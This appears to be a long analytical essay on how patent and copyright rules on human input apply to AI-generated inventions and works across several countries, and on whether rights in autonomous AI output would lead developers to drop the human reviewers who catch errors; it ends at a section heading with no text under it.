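# Legal rewards for autonomous AI output and their effect on safety incentives

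## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most legal systems grant patents and copyrights only for inventions and works that a human had a sufficient part in making. Suppose a drug company asks an AI system it owns, in one line, for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The system designs candidates, scores them in simulation and returns a compound that works, and the company applies for a patent on it. If the company is candid about how it got the compound, the application will probably fail, because nobody at the company invented anything. Some scholars and litigants think it should succeed. They and the defenders of the present rule argue mostly about innovation and fairness, but the dispute may also bear on safety. Rewarding output that no human shaped could give developers a reason to remove people from the work sooner, including some who may have been catching mistakes.

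The case is close to current practice. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that turns a drug-discovery goal in everyday language into a computational screening campaign. The agent picks the scientific tools, reviews their results and adjusts the next steps. One request can start calculations for a whole collection of molecules. The agent produces candidate molecules and predicted properties, so somebody still has to make and test the molecules.

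An *output right* is a patent, copyright or similar exclusive right in something an AI system produced, rather than in the system itself, which people designed and built. The *human-input requirement* is the rule that an output right arises only if a person made a sufficient creative or inventive contribution. *Autonomous output* is an invention or work with too little human contribution to meet that requirement, like the drug company's compound.

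### What patents and copyrights give

A patent is an exclusive right to a product or a process, and a chemical compound can be such a product. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, sets out the basic terms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nobody else may commercially make, use, import or sell the invention without the owner's consent, generally for 20 years from the application date. The invention must be new, have an industrial use, and involve an "inventive step", meaning that it would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The right applies only in the country or region that granted it. Because the term starts at filing, a drug can spend years of it awaiting regulatory approval, and some countries extend the term to compensate.

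Copyright, by contrast, covers the expression in a text, picture, piece of music or computer program, and leaves the underlying ideas and methods free for anyone to use. It generally arises as soon as the author creates the work, with no application. It also lasts much longer. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, sets a minimum of the author's life plus fifty years for most works, and the United States and the European Union generally give seventy. Copyright would do little for the drug company, since it might cover a report about the molecule but not the molecule itself. It may be the main right available to a firm that generates songs or software. However, a term that runs from the author's death has no obvious starting point when no person wrote the work.

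The usual justification for both rights is that they encourage firms to pay for research that competitors could otherwise copy. Any number of people can use the same knowledge at once, so a competitor who spent nothing on research can undersell the firm that paid for it. An exclusive right lets that firm charge enough to recover its costs.

Patents also serve to make inventions public, a purpose copyright mostly lacks. The applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. Without patents, firms would keep more of their inventions secret, and others would waste effort rediscovering them. WIPO's *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI* (2024), a toolkit for policymakers, lists two benefits more relevant to safety: publication lets others see the invention and its manufacturing process, and a register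 of owners makes it easier for regulators to trace whoever is responsible.

Patents can also help bring a product to market. A promising molecule needs much more work before it becomes a medicine, and a company will hesitate to pay for clinical trials if rivals can sell the same compound the day after approval. The WIPO toolkit points out that innovation generally takes capital and a good deal of non-inventive work, both before and after the invention. A patent might be unnecessary for an invention that needed neither the capital nor the additional work.

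AI changes how much each of these reasons matters. If one line of text and a night of computing produce the compound, the company has less creation cost to recover, though it still has to pay for the AI system and for running it. The trials cost as much as before, so in medicine the case for an output right depends heavily on the development that follows the invention. That reason largely doesn't apply to a generated picture, which needs almost no development before sale.

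### How much the human contributes

"Made by AI" covers very different amounts of human work. The WIPO toolkit describes a spectrum from "AI-assisted" inventions, where people use AI as a tool, to "AI-generated" ones, where a system invents without material human input, with categories that blend at the edges. Four steps along that spectrum are enough to show where the proposed reward would apply.

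At one end, AI is an instrument. The toolkit's example is JAEGER, a platform that the drug company Novartis uses to search for antimalarial drugs. JAEGER generated new virtual molecules. Novartis's scientists used other AI tools and their own intuition to pick two of the most promising, then synthesised them and confirmed that they acted strongly against malaria. People set the problem, judged the answers and did the testing. Newer tools can be used the same way. For example, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches chemical compounds and proposes new ones.

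With more autonomy, the AI system supplies the central idea while people steer and select. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company connected its GPT-5.4 model to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI with an automated laboratory. The open-ended goal was to improve one of several important classes of reaction. Scientists wrote the prompts, and the system generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists then read the few highest-ranked proposals and chose four to test. OpenAI reported one in detail, the model's suggestion to use a mild oxidant to improve a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. People corrected the experimental plans, most notably by ruling out a solvent that they feared would react with some of the other chemicals, and repeated key experiments by hand.

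Molecule.one's web page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, describes the same project without mentioning any chemists. In its account, GPT-5.4 and Maria pick the research area, generate and rate the proposals, and run the experiments. Both accounts could be true, but a company has reason to mention the chemists when it wants a patent under the human-input requirement and to leave them out when it is selling autonomous research. Anyone measuring how much humans contribute has to account for both motives.

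The next case is a bare request, such as the WIPO toolkit's example of an operator who types "find a drug that cures cancer X" and gets one. The toolkit expresses doubt that posing such a problem amounts to an inventive act. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes a similar case. Citrini is an investment newsletter, and the five people on the project had little or no scientific training. They spent a session at the offices of the AI company Anthropic choosing a target and preparing a prompt for its Claude model. Overnight, Claude ran more than 300 sub-agents to design and score a set of proteins. Then, as instructed and without further human input, it sent the designs to a laboratory for synthesis and testing. The team planned a later session to review and refine the output, so its role was not quite limited to making a request.

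At the far end, nobody asks for the invention. The best-known claim of this kind concerns DABUS, a system that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler built from two neural networks, one to generate ideas and one to evaluate them. Thaler says it invented a food container and a flashing emergency light on its own. WIPO reported in 2024 that many computer scientists did not think AI had reached that stage. Research on AI autonomy treats the choice of objective as a separate threshold. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an AI model for mathematics and search, a system at the second-highest level of autonomy works independently toward goals that people set, and only a system at the highest level also finds the goals. The paper rates autonomy task by task, which makes sense for inventions too, because people may simply request a result at one stage of a drug project and closely direct the AI at another.

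The proposed reward would begin somewhere between cases where a person makes a selection and cases where a person only makes a request. WIPO's *Creating and inventing with AI* explains that in the United States an inventor must contribute to *conception*, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in one's mind. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) likewise rules out copyright protection where a person only supplied prompts.

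The exact point depends on how hard the human's part was. Abbott (2019), a law professor who led the team that filed patent applications for DABUS's inventions, suggests that someone who instructs an AI system may be an inventor if framing the problem took inventive skill, but not if the problem was obvious or already well understood. He says someone who picks the best of many outputs may also be an inventor if picking took skill, but not if the output's value was obvious. A programmer may qualify by designing a system for the specific problem, though probably not by improving its general abilities. If none of these people qualifies, Abbott would still allow a patent, list the AI system as inventor and give ownership to the system's owner. The WIPO toolkit lists other options, including a new *special right* (lawyers say *sui generis*) for AI-generated inventions, which could expire sooner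 than a patent.

A legal right to autonomous AI output therefore changes nothing where a person already qualifies as inventor or author. It matters to a developer deciding whether to leave out the human contribution needed for an ordinary patent or copyright.

### From a legal reward to a less safe system

The worry about safety is a chain of three claims, and the evidence has to support each of them in turn:

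1. An output right raises the return on autonomy, that is, the profit a developer can expect from working without human contributors.
2. The higher return leads developers to remove humans from the work, or to remove them sooner.
3. Removing those humans lowers safety.

An AI system gains nothing from holding a patent, so a patent can affect the return only through the people and companies that build, own or use the system. *AI Invents—But Should It Get Patents, Too?*, Michael Rosen's 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Abbott's argument that such patents "would make inventive AI more valuable" and so encourage its development. The size of that gain depends on what the owner could have done without a patent. Firms also protect inventions by secrecy, by reaching the market first and by marketing, and the WIPO toolkit notes that in some industries these methods may matter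 more than patents. The gain is smaller still if a firm can name an employee as the inventor. According to Abbott, patent offices generally do not object to what applicants report about inventorship, and some of the earliest applicants with AI-generated inventions said their attorneys had advised them to list themselves as inventors.

A higher return does not necessarily change who does the work. It matters most to a developer who was keeping a chemist partly to get the patent. Another company might let its chemists go because they are slow and expensive, regardless of patent law, and a third might keep them because the AI system's proposals often fail in the laboratory. An output right would change both companies' profits but not their staffing. The right could still affect staffing indirectly. If investors expect autonomous output to earn patents, they may put more money into AI systems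 that need no human contributor, which would make such systems cheaper and better even for companies that never considered patents.

Whether safety suffers depends on what the departing people were doing. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports on an agent that made a small error in drug research and carried on, and asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that automated science could "automate error" and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. A chemist who reads each proposal before it reaches the laboratory might catch an error or prevent a dangerous action, but one who only adds a finishing touch to the molecule, so that the company has someone to name on the application, might not.

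Contributing to content means supplying or choosing part of what an AI system invents or writes, while *safety oversight* means checking to prevent harm. One person can do both, as OpenAI's chemists did when they chose which proposals entered the laboratory. But the human-input requirement concerns only the content, and at Citrini the biosecurity controls came from the company that supplied the model.

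Safety oversight also varies in strength. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers set limits on AI autonomy, distinguishes three forms: approval, where a person signs off before the AI system's work takes effect; veto, where the system acts and a person can override it afterwards; and monitoring, where a person only watches. A *human in the loop* is someone who must approve, correct or stop the system's steps while it works, rather than only watch. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) includes a level of autonomy at which AI carries out substantial parts of the research and people keep the authority to verify and accept the results. A developer at that level might have no one who qualifies as an inventor, even if people check everything. The money and delay those checks require are part of a developer's *safety effort*, meaning the time, money and delay it accepts to reduce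 the chance or size of harm.

Lawmakers can also influence safety effort without changing patent law. Wang (2025), in *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity*, argues that there are defensible reasons both for granting and for refusing patents on inventions with reduced human input. The paper also argues that patent law needs AI regulation alongside it to govern such inventions. A legislature could grant output rights and separately require human approval of dangerous steps. The effect of those rights on safety would then depend a good deal on how well regulators enforced that requirement.

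## What the law now requires of humans

The effect of a new right in AI output depends on how much of that output the law now refuses to protect. The human-input requirement looks strict in the statutes, but applicants can often meet it with little human work, at least until someone challenges them in court.

### The DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler is responsible for most of the case law on AI inventors. From 2018 he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light in more than a dozen jurisdictions, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor and claiming the rights as its owner. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) describes the result as "a wall of rejections".

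In the United States, the dispute reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, as *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges read that word to mean a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, the patent law firm Sterne Kessler points out that the ruling interprets a statute rather than the Constitution, so Congress could change the rule by passing an ordinary law.

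The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023, holding that an inventor must be a natural person under the Patents Act 1977. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, as the owner of a cow owns its calf, but the court held that this rule covers physical things, not inventions. It added that the case might well have gone differently if he had called himself the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

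Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an inventor must be human, but it accepted a form on which Thaler named himself and noted that he had prompted his AI system, DABUS, to generate the invention. An Australian judge had gone further in July 2021 and accepted DABUS itself as the inventor, but five judges reversed that decision on appeal the next year.

Only South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, also in July 2021. Its patent office checks the paperwork but not the substance of an application, so the grant is very weak evidence that South African law allows a machine to invent.

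None of these courts had to decide how much a person must contribute to an invention, because the applicant insisted that no human had invented anything. A company with a valuable molecule is unlikely to say that in writing.

### How the United States tests a human contribution

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tried to fill the gap in February 2024 with guidance for its examiners. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about which of several people counted as joint inventors. To qualify, a person had to satisfy all three of the *Pannu* factors:

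1. The person contributed significantly to the conception of the invention or to its *reduction to practice*, which means getting it to work.
2. The contribution was not insignificant in quality beside the invention as a whole.
3. The person did more than explain well-known ideas or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

An examiner had to apply the test to each of the patent's *claims*, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. If the examiner had reason to think no named person had contributed significantly to a claim, the claim failed, however good the invention was.

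The office's explanation of how the factors would apply to AI was close to Abbott's view of when people who pose problems, pick outputs or design systems might be inventors. The office added that a person might qualify by writing a prompt for a specific problem to get a particular solution, by significantly altering the output, or by running a successful experiment with it.

In one of the office's worked examples, two engineers asked an AI system to design a transaxle for a remote-control car. They were not its inventors if they simply adopted the design or built it from the system's description. They could become inventors of a version they changed through their own experiments.

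Under the same guidance, a person who only owned or oversaw an AI system was not an inventor of what it produced, so the 2024 test did not reward safety oversight alone.

In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of this. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) keeps the *Pannu* factors for deciding which of several human contributors are joint inventors, but drops them for one person working with AI. The office reasoned that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person, so no question of joint inventorship arises.

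A lone human inventor must now meet the ordinary test of conception. The inventor must have had a specific, settled solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must cover every element of the claim and be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experimentation. The inventor must also be able to describe the invention in detail.

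Taken literally, this standard is harder to meet than the 2024 test, because a sole inventor must supply the whole idea, while a joint inventor needs to supply only a significant part of it. A chemist who contributed a third of a molecule's design and left the rest to AI might have passed in 2024 and could fail now.

In practice the new guidance probably lets people claim more, because the office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" while remaining tools of the human who conceived the invention. Suppose the drug company's chemist reads the structure that the system found overnight and understands it completely. If a colleague had designed the molecule, the chemist would only have learned of someone else's invention. But because the system counts as a tool, the chemist can claim to be the first person to have conceived the complete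 idea.

Sterne Kessler accuses the office of skipping the question of whether this counts as conception. It argues that the guidance treats who conceived the invention and whom an applicant may legally name as a single question. One of its examples is an antibiotic, DN1. An AI system generated 30 million candidate compounds, filtering and selection cut them to 22, and scientists made and tested those and found one that worked well. American courts have held that testing a molecule someone else conceived does not make the tester an inventor. They have also held that a person who identifies the specific active structure may be an inventor if nobody had conceived the molecule before. DN1's chemists fall under the first rule if the AI system's proposal counts as a prior conception, and arguably under the second if it doesn't.

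Examiners will seldom investigate whether the people named on an application really invented what it claims, because the USPTO presumes that they did. The office tells examiners to reject claims in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but an applicant who leaves the system off the form may never be asked about it. The office does block one way around the rule. Applicants often file first in one country and then rely on that filing date in others. The USPTO won't accept the earlier date if the foreign application names an AI tool as the sole inventor, so Thaler could not use the filing date of his South African patent.

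A court hearing a later challenge to the patent can examine the laboratory's records and doesn't have to accept the office's view of AI. The guidance applies to examiners' work and does not change the statute. As of November 2026, judges had not ruled on the tool approach, according to a law firm's alert reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單*.

That alert also suggests what careful companies will try to show. A prompt that supplies genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes meeting set conditions is good evidence that the AI system was carrying out a human's plan. A request to find possible treatments in all available cancer data is poor evidence, so the company would have to point to creative selection or testing by a person afterwards. Either kind of human contribution can be brief, and neither requires anyone to be present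 while the system is running.

### What a mistake about the inventor can cost

A patent that names the wrong inventors can be worthless, as a dispute over a cable railing confirmed in April 2026. The owner of Fortress Iron, a railing company, had an idea for a ready-assembled cable railing, and an employee sketched it. The cables twisted when workers tightened them. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes that went into the final design, but Fortress's two patents named only the owner and his employee.

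Fortress later sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, and conceded during the case that Lin and Huang were co-inventors. American law allows a patent owner to correct an honest mistake of this kind. Fortress found Lin and added him, but Huang had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details. A court can order a correction only after every party concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. Judge Lourie (2026), in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, held for the Federal Circuit that Huang was such a party, so the patents could not be corrected and both were invalid. The court rejected Fortress's argument that naming one true inventor should be enough.

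The case did not involve AI, but lawyers soon applied it to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) considers a patent that names a human inventor, where documents in a lawsuit later reveal that an AI system conceived the whole invention. Fortress might have found Huang, but this patent's owner would have no one to substitute, because an AI system can never be an inventor. That seems right, and the drug company would be in the same position if a court refused to treat reading the output as conception.

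No court has decided whether one claim without a human inventor invalidates a whole patent, including the claims that people did invent. The alert that 商傳媒 reported warns that it could, and calls such a claim a poison pill. *Fortress Iron* doesn't settle the question, because the owners in that case had left out a person, and an AI system is not a person. If a chemist invented the first claim and nobody invented the second, a patent that names only the chemist arguably lists its inventors correctly. American law generally judges the validity of each claim separately, so the second might fail alone. Until a court decides, a cautious company has reason to make sure that a person contributed to every claim.

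Poor records create a different problem. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes AI-assisted projects whose files show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. The owner cannot correct a list of inventors without knowing who belongs on it. Deliberately deceiving the patent office, known as *inequitable conduct*, is riskier still. IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026) explains that a court can refuse to enforce the patent because of it, even if the names are later corrected.

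These risks matter only when somebody challenges a patent, and most patents are never litigated. Patents on successful drugs are an exception, because makers of generic copies have a strong reason to challenge them. So the human-input requirement probably matters most in medicine, where patents are worth most, and very little for a minor software patent that its owner never enforces.

### Prompts and copyright in the United States

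Thaler also brought the main American copyright case. He tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by another of his AI systems, and listed the system as its sole author. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), he told the law firm that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court declined to consider whether Thaler himself might be the author, because he had given up that argument. The Supreme Court refused to review the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

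As with DABUS, Thaler claimed no human contribution, so his case didn't settle how much is required of ordinary users, who at least write prompts. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give the user copyright in the output, because they only convey ideas and the user doesn't control how the system turns those ideas into particular lines and colours. In support, the office entered identical prompts and got very different results. It left open whether future systems might give users enough control.

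Tianxiang He's *Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability* (2026) describes two registrations that show how the rule applies. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the office protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which came from the image generator Midjourney. The office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because the applicant had repeatedly selected AI-generated elements and combined them into one image. It has registered hundreds of works that contain some AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose such material if there is more than a trivial amount, and describe what the human did.

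In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a federal court in Colorado is considering whether extensive prompting can earn a copyright. The plaintiff used more than 600 prompts to refine an image and is challenging the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown. If the plaintiff wins, long sessions of prompting would earn a copyright while a single request still might not, which would increase the reward for keeping a person involved.

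The belief that AI output has no copyright rests largely on these American disputes, as the law scholar Andrés Guadamuz (2026) argues in *AI has no copyright?*. He thinks this matters most for software. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024. Some of that code may have a human author, since programmers choose, arrange and rewrite AI output. Even so, the share tripled while the American rule on human authorship was in force, so doubt about copyright was evidently not enough to keep people writing the code by hand.

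### Prompts and copyright in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), a case before the Beijing Internet Court, the defendant had reposted a picture that the plaintiff made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The plaintiff had entered around 150 prompts, adjusted the settings and sorted through the results until he was satisfied. The judges accepted that the AI model had drawn the picture, but found that the plaintiff's choices expressed his aesthetic judgement. They treated the model as his tool, much as the American patent office would two years later.

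A court in Changshu, near Shanghai, also protected an image in a case that became widely known in 2025. The plaintiff had generated the image with AI and then edited it in ordinary software. Two businesses used it or an adaptation without permission, and he received compensation.

Other Chinese plaintiffs have lost. In *Feng v. Zhangjiagang*, a designer had used Midjourney to produce fanciful chairs, and a furniture company copied them. The court refused protection because the designer could not prove a sufficient contribution. The designer had kept no original record of the prompting, and the same prompts would not produce the same chairs again. The judges said that a user who enters one round of simple prompts usually cannot decide the details of the result. The Beijing Internet Court ruled similarly in *Zhou v. One Beijing Company*, so even the court that decided *Li v. Liu* does not protect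 prompted images automatically.

The Chinese rule thus favours people who revise their prompts, make choices and keep records. It gives a developer some reason to retain a person who directs the content, though the developer could easily satisfy it with someone who knows nothing about safety. Tianxiang He points out that in all of these cases, the people seeking copyright volunteered that they had used AI. If claimants don't disclose this, a court or registry can hardly tell, and has traditionally assumed that a picture or text came from a human. A dishonest claimant may therefore already enjoy the equivalent of an output right.

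### Countries that protect works without an author

Since 1988, British law has explicitly granted copyright in literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation" of the work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years from creation. That person will usually be whoever typed the prompt into a general-purpose AI system, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so a single simple request could be enough to secure copyright.

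The rule applies only to original works, and courts have since defined originality as the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting personal choices. A work without a human author seems unable to pass that test, and nobody has resolved this problem. The government thinks a court is unlikely to find that the provision can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but the government cannot say how a judge would define an original work by a machine. Tianxiang He counts only one English decision that has tested the provision, a 2006 case about video games, decided long before generative AI.

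The UK Government now wants to abolish the protection. Ministers in 1988 hoped it would encourage investment in AI, but a government report in March 2026 found minimal evidence that anyone used it or that it materially affected creativity and innovation. Of those who answered the relevant questions in the government's online survey, 78 per cent did not want to keep it. The report proposes removing the protection and continuing to monitor in the meantime, so the statute remains unchanged. In a House of Commons letter dated 13 October 2026, *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the Commons culture committee complained that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take on AI, and asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

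Abolition would mainly affect text and still images, because British law also protects sound recordings and films and gives the rights to their producers, regardless of human creativity. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so does an AI-generated song. A firm that makes AI music or video would keep that protection.

India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have rules similar to the British one, mostly untested in court. India's Copyright Office refused an application that named DABUS as the author after Thaler would not amend it, but it took the view that AI-generated work can receive copyright (Thyagarajan, 2026, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*).

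Of the rights covered here, Ukraine's comes closest to rewarding autonomous output, because a human contribution takes an object outside its scope. Ukraine's 2023 copyright law created a special right in "non-original objects" that a computer program generates without a person directly taking part in forming them. The object must differ from similar existing ones. The right goes to the owner or licensed user of the program and lasts 25 years, counted from the start of the year after the object was generated. A work that a person creates with a computer's help gets ordinary copyright instead.

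Both countries still offer more to someone who does contribute, since ordinary copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, but the difference in money is modest. If a work earns the same amount every year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and ordinary copyright would run for 110 years, then 50 years of protection is worth about 92 per cent of that copyright's present value, and 25 years about 71 per cent. Most works earn most of their income early, so the gap will usually be smaller. A firm choosing between a bare prompt and a paid illustrator would therefore gain little from the longer term.

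The following table gives the position as of December 2026. Copyright terms are those for works by individuals.

| Jurisdiction and subject | Human input required | Right and term |
|---|---|---|
| United States, inventions | One or more people must have conceived the invention; AI counts as a tool | Patent, 20 years from filing |
| United States, works | A person must have created the expression; prompts alone are not enough | Copyright, life plus 70 years |
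| United Kingdom, inventions | A human inventor; the Supreme Court left AI-assisted inventions open | Patent, 20 years from filing |
| United Kingdom, ordinary works | A person's own creative choices | Copyright, life plus 70 years |
| United Kingdom, computer-generated works | No author, but someone must have made the necessary arrangements | Copyright, 50 years from creation; the government proposes to remove it |
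| Germany, inventions | A human inventor, who may be the person who prompted the AI system | Patent, 20 years from filing |
| South Africa, inventions | The office does not examine human input before grant | Patent, 20 years from filing |
| European Union, works | A person's own intellectual creation | Copyright, life plus 70 years |
| China, works | Creative choices through prompts, settings or edits, with evidence of them | Copyright, life plus 50 years |
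| India, computer-generated works | A person must have caused the work to be created; largely untested | Copyright, life plus 60 years |
| Ukraine, non-original computer-generated objects | None; direct human participation in forming the object excludes it | Special right, 25 years from the year after generation |

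## The policy arguments for and against output rights

### Abbott's case for patents on AI-generated inventions

Ryan Abbott, who led the legal team behind the DABUS applications, thinks legislators should let companies patent inventions that no human conceived. He made an early case for this in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) and restated it in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (Abbott, 2023).

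He accepts that a patent cannot motivate an AI system, but it can motivate the people who build, buy and run one. A company that can patent what its system invents will earn more from each invention, so it will use the system more and pay more for a better one. Developers who expect those sales will build more inventive systems, and the public will get more inventions.

Abbott wants Congress to amend the Patent Act so that how an invention was made can never rule out a patent. If no person qualified as inventor, the application would list the AI system instead, and the patent would belong to the system's owner. Listing the system would tell the public how the invention was made and stop someone who merely asked a question from taking credit for ingenuity. Abbott would accept other fixes, such as naming the user as a stand-in, if the alternative were no patent.

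Abbott also argues that Congress has already settled the principle that how an invention was made should not count against it. American courts used to look for a "flash of genius" in an invention, until Congress ended that test by statute in 1952. Abbott thinks *Thaler v. Vidal* brought the test back, because the decision bars patents on anything an AI system conceived. The Federal Circuit read the 1952 provision more narrowly, as a rule about obviousness only.

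Abbott wants output rights to speed up the automation of research. He told the senators that suitable rules would "accelerate the use and development of AI", and he hopes this will lead to new medicines and cleaner energy. So a leading advocate of output rights agrees with people who worry about safety that these rights would raise the return on autonomy. Both could be wrong, and past patent reforms are better evidence of how research responds to changes in patent law.

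Abbott doesn't want the law to favour machines, though. In written answers to the subcommittee a month later, Abbott (2023) opposed a special right for AI output, because businesses might then choose between a machine and a person based on the legal benefits rather than on which is better at innovating. He thinks the law already distorts that choice in both directions, since refusing patents for AI output favours human researchers and payroll taxes favour machines.

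De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, make the same point about a company that could develop a vaccine either with pharmacologists or with an AI system. They add that applicants would describe their inventions as human or artificial, whichever was more advantageous. When the US patent office began giving business-method applications a second review in 2000, applicants reworded theirs to avoid it.

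On this view, an output right would only remove a penalty on autonomy. That may make the right fairer, but it makes little difference to what developers do. A company that kept a chemist partly to get the patent would still lose that reason.

Neutral patent law also leads companies to the right choice only if they bear the costs of both options. If working without the chemist makes an accident more likely, and most of the harm would fall on other people, a company will leave the chemist out too often. Abbott's separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI might correct some of this. But in the Senate testimony, he raises risk only in his opening remarks and his advice on regulation. His case for patents doesn't address whether more autonomous research would be safe.

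### Whether developers need the extra reward

Developers can already obtain rights in the AI systems themselves. Patent Progress, an advocacy blog, argues that anyone who designs a better inventing machine can patent the machine, and that this patent is enough incentive. An additional patent on the output would be a windfall for an owner who had done nothing inventive.

Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, replies that a patent on the system is worth little if everything the system invents is free to copy. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a system will find ten useful compounds, each worth $20 million to a company with exclusive rights and $1 million to a company without them. A buyer would pay up to $200 million for the system if the compounds were patentable, but only $10 million if they weren't. The developer's own patent stops rivals from selling copies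 of the system, but a buyer still wouldn't pay more than $10 million, because most of the value would go to whoever copies the compounds.

The argument is sound for a specialised developer that sells a drug-discovery system to other companies. It is weaker for a general-purpose model such as Claude, because much of the revenue comes from uses where the customer has no interest in a patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues note that it may also not apply to a company that both runs the system and sells the resulting products, since the products may earn it enough. And where a buyer can get the patent anyway by naming a chemist as the inventor, the gap between $200 million and $10 million mostly disappears.

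This last point also weakens one of Patent Progress's arguments, that AI has boomed without any right in its output. Companies may have invested partly because they expected to name an employee and get their patents. The boom shows that developers didn't need a change in the law, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave if patent offices and courts strictly enforced the human-input requirement.

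De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest treating the system and everything it invents as one "mega invention", which is expensive to create and almost free to extend. Developers might earn too little from such systems to build them if they had no rights in the output. But if every output were patented, the reward would grow with each invention and eventually far exceed what developers needed as an incentive. They conclude that the incentive argument doesn't settle whether to grant rights in the output.

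If AI makes inventions very cheap to produce, many should appear whether or not anyone can patent them. The ban on patenting obvious inventions could exclude these. Patent Progress argues that if anyone can run the AI system, its output takes only ordinary skill to produce and is therefore obvious.

Abbott largely agrees. He thinks that once AI becomes the standard means of research in a field, examiners should ask what would be obvious to the AI. An invention would then be patentable only if commonly used systems couldn't easily reproduce it. Applicants would have to disclose when AI had helped conceive an invention, so the patent office could tell which fields had reached this stage. He accepts that every invention might one day be obvious, in which case the patent office would stop granting patents.

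Abbott expects that under his test a patent might require an unusual insight, a system that outperforms others or, most likely, specialised data that others lack. An output right would then give the largest rewards to work by the most capable or unusual systems. People probably have the least experience of supervising these systems, so it seems unwise to add a reason to run them without supervisors. Abbott doesn't consider this effect.

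Dornis doubts that the filter would work. The examiner must grant the patent unless she can show that the invention was obvious, and the firms with the strongest systems have good reason to keep secret what those systems can do. Running the applicant's system again wouldn't show whether the invention was obvious, because the system may give a different answer each time. He calls such a test "nothing but a game of chance". If he is right, patent offices would grant many patents on routine autonomous output.

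### Who would accumulate the rights

Because each further invention costs so little, whoever can run the most AI systems could file the most patent applications. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect the owners of inventing machines to build vast portfolios. They cite an economic model by Choi and Gerlach in which a larger portfolio at one firm reduces a rival's incentive to develop a new product. They also expect more *patent thickets*, where a manufacturer needs permission from many owners of overlapping patents to sell one product. King similarly objects that a few organisations with rights over enormous numbers of possible discoveries could obstruct later scientific research.

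Patent offices would struggle with the volume of applications. When applications on fragments of DNA surged in the 1990s, the US office estimated that a single examiner would need more than 90 years to get through them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that the office could certify an AI system that reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions, then presume that its later inventions deserve patents. These patents might expire sooner than usual, or the owner might have to license them on fair terms. The office would recheck the system regularly and after any major change to it. As described, the check would cover only the quality of the inventions, although an office with that much access to the system could also ask how people supervise it.

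Dornis thinks that access to data matters more than anything else and already favours a few large companies. He still expects patents to help small firms, which often lack the resources to rely on secrecy. That seems right for a small firm with one good compound, but less likely to hold if a large competitor can apply for patents on ten thousand neighbouring compounds in the same week. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest higher fees for owners of large portfolios, which would at least make that strategy more expensive.

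None of these papers discusses how concentration would affect safety. Regulators might find a few large owners easier to watch than hundreds of small ones. But patents go to the first to file, so a company that pauses to check its system's work risks losing the patent to one that doesn't.

### Paying for development and testing

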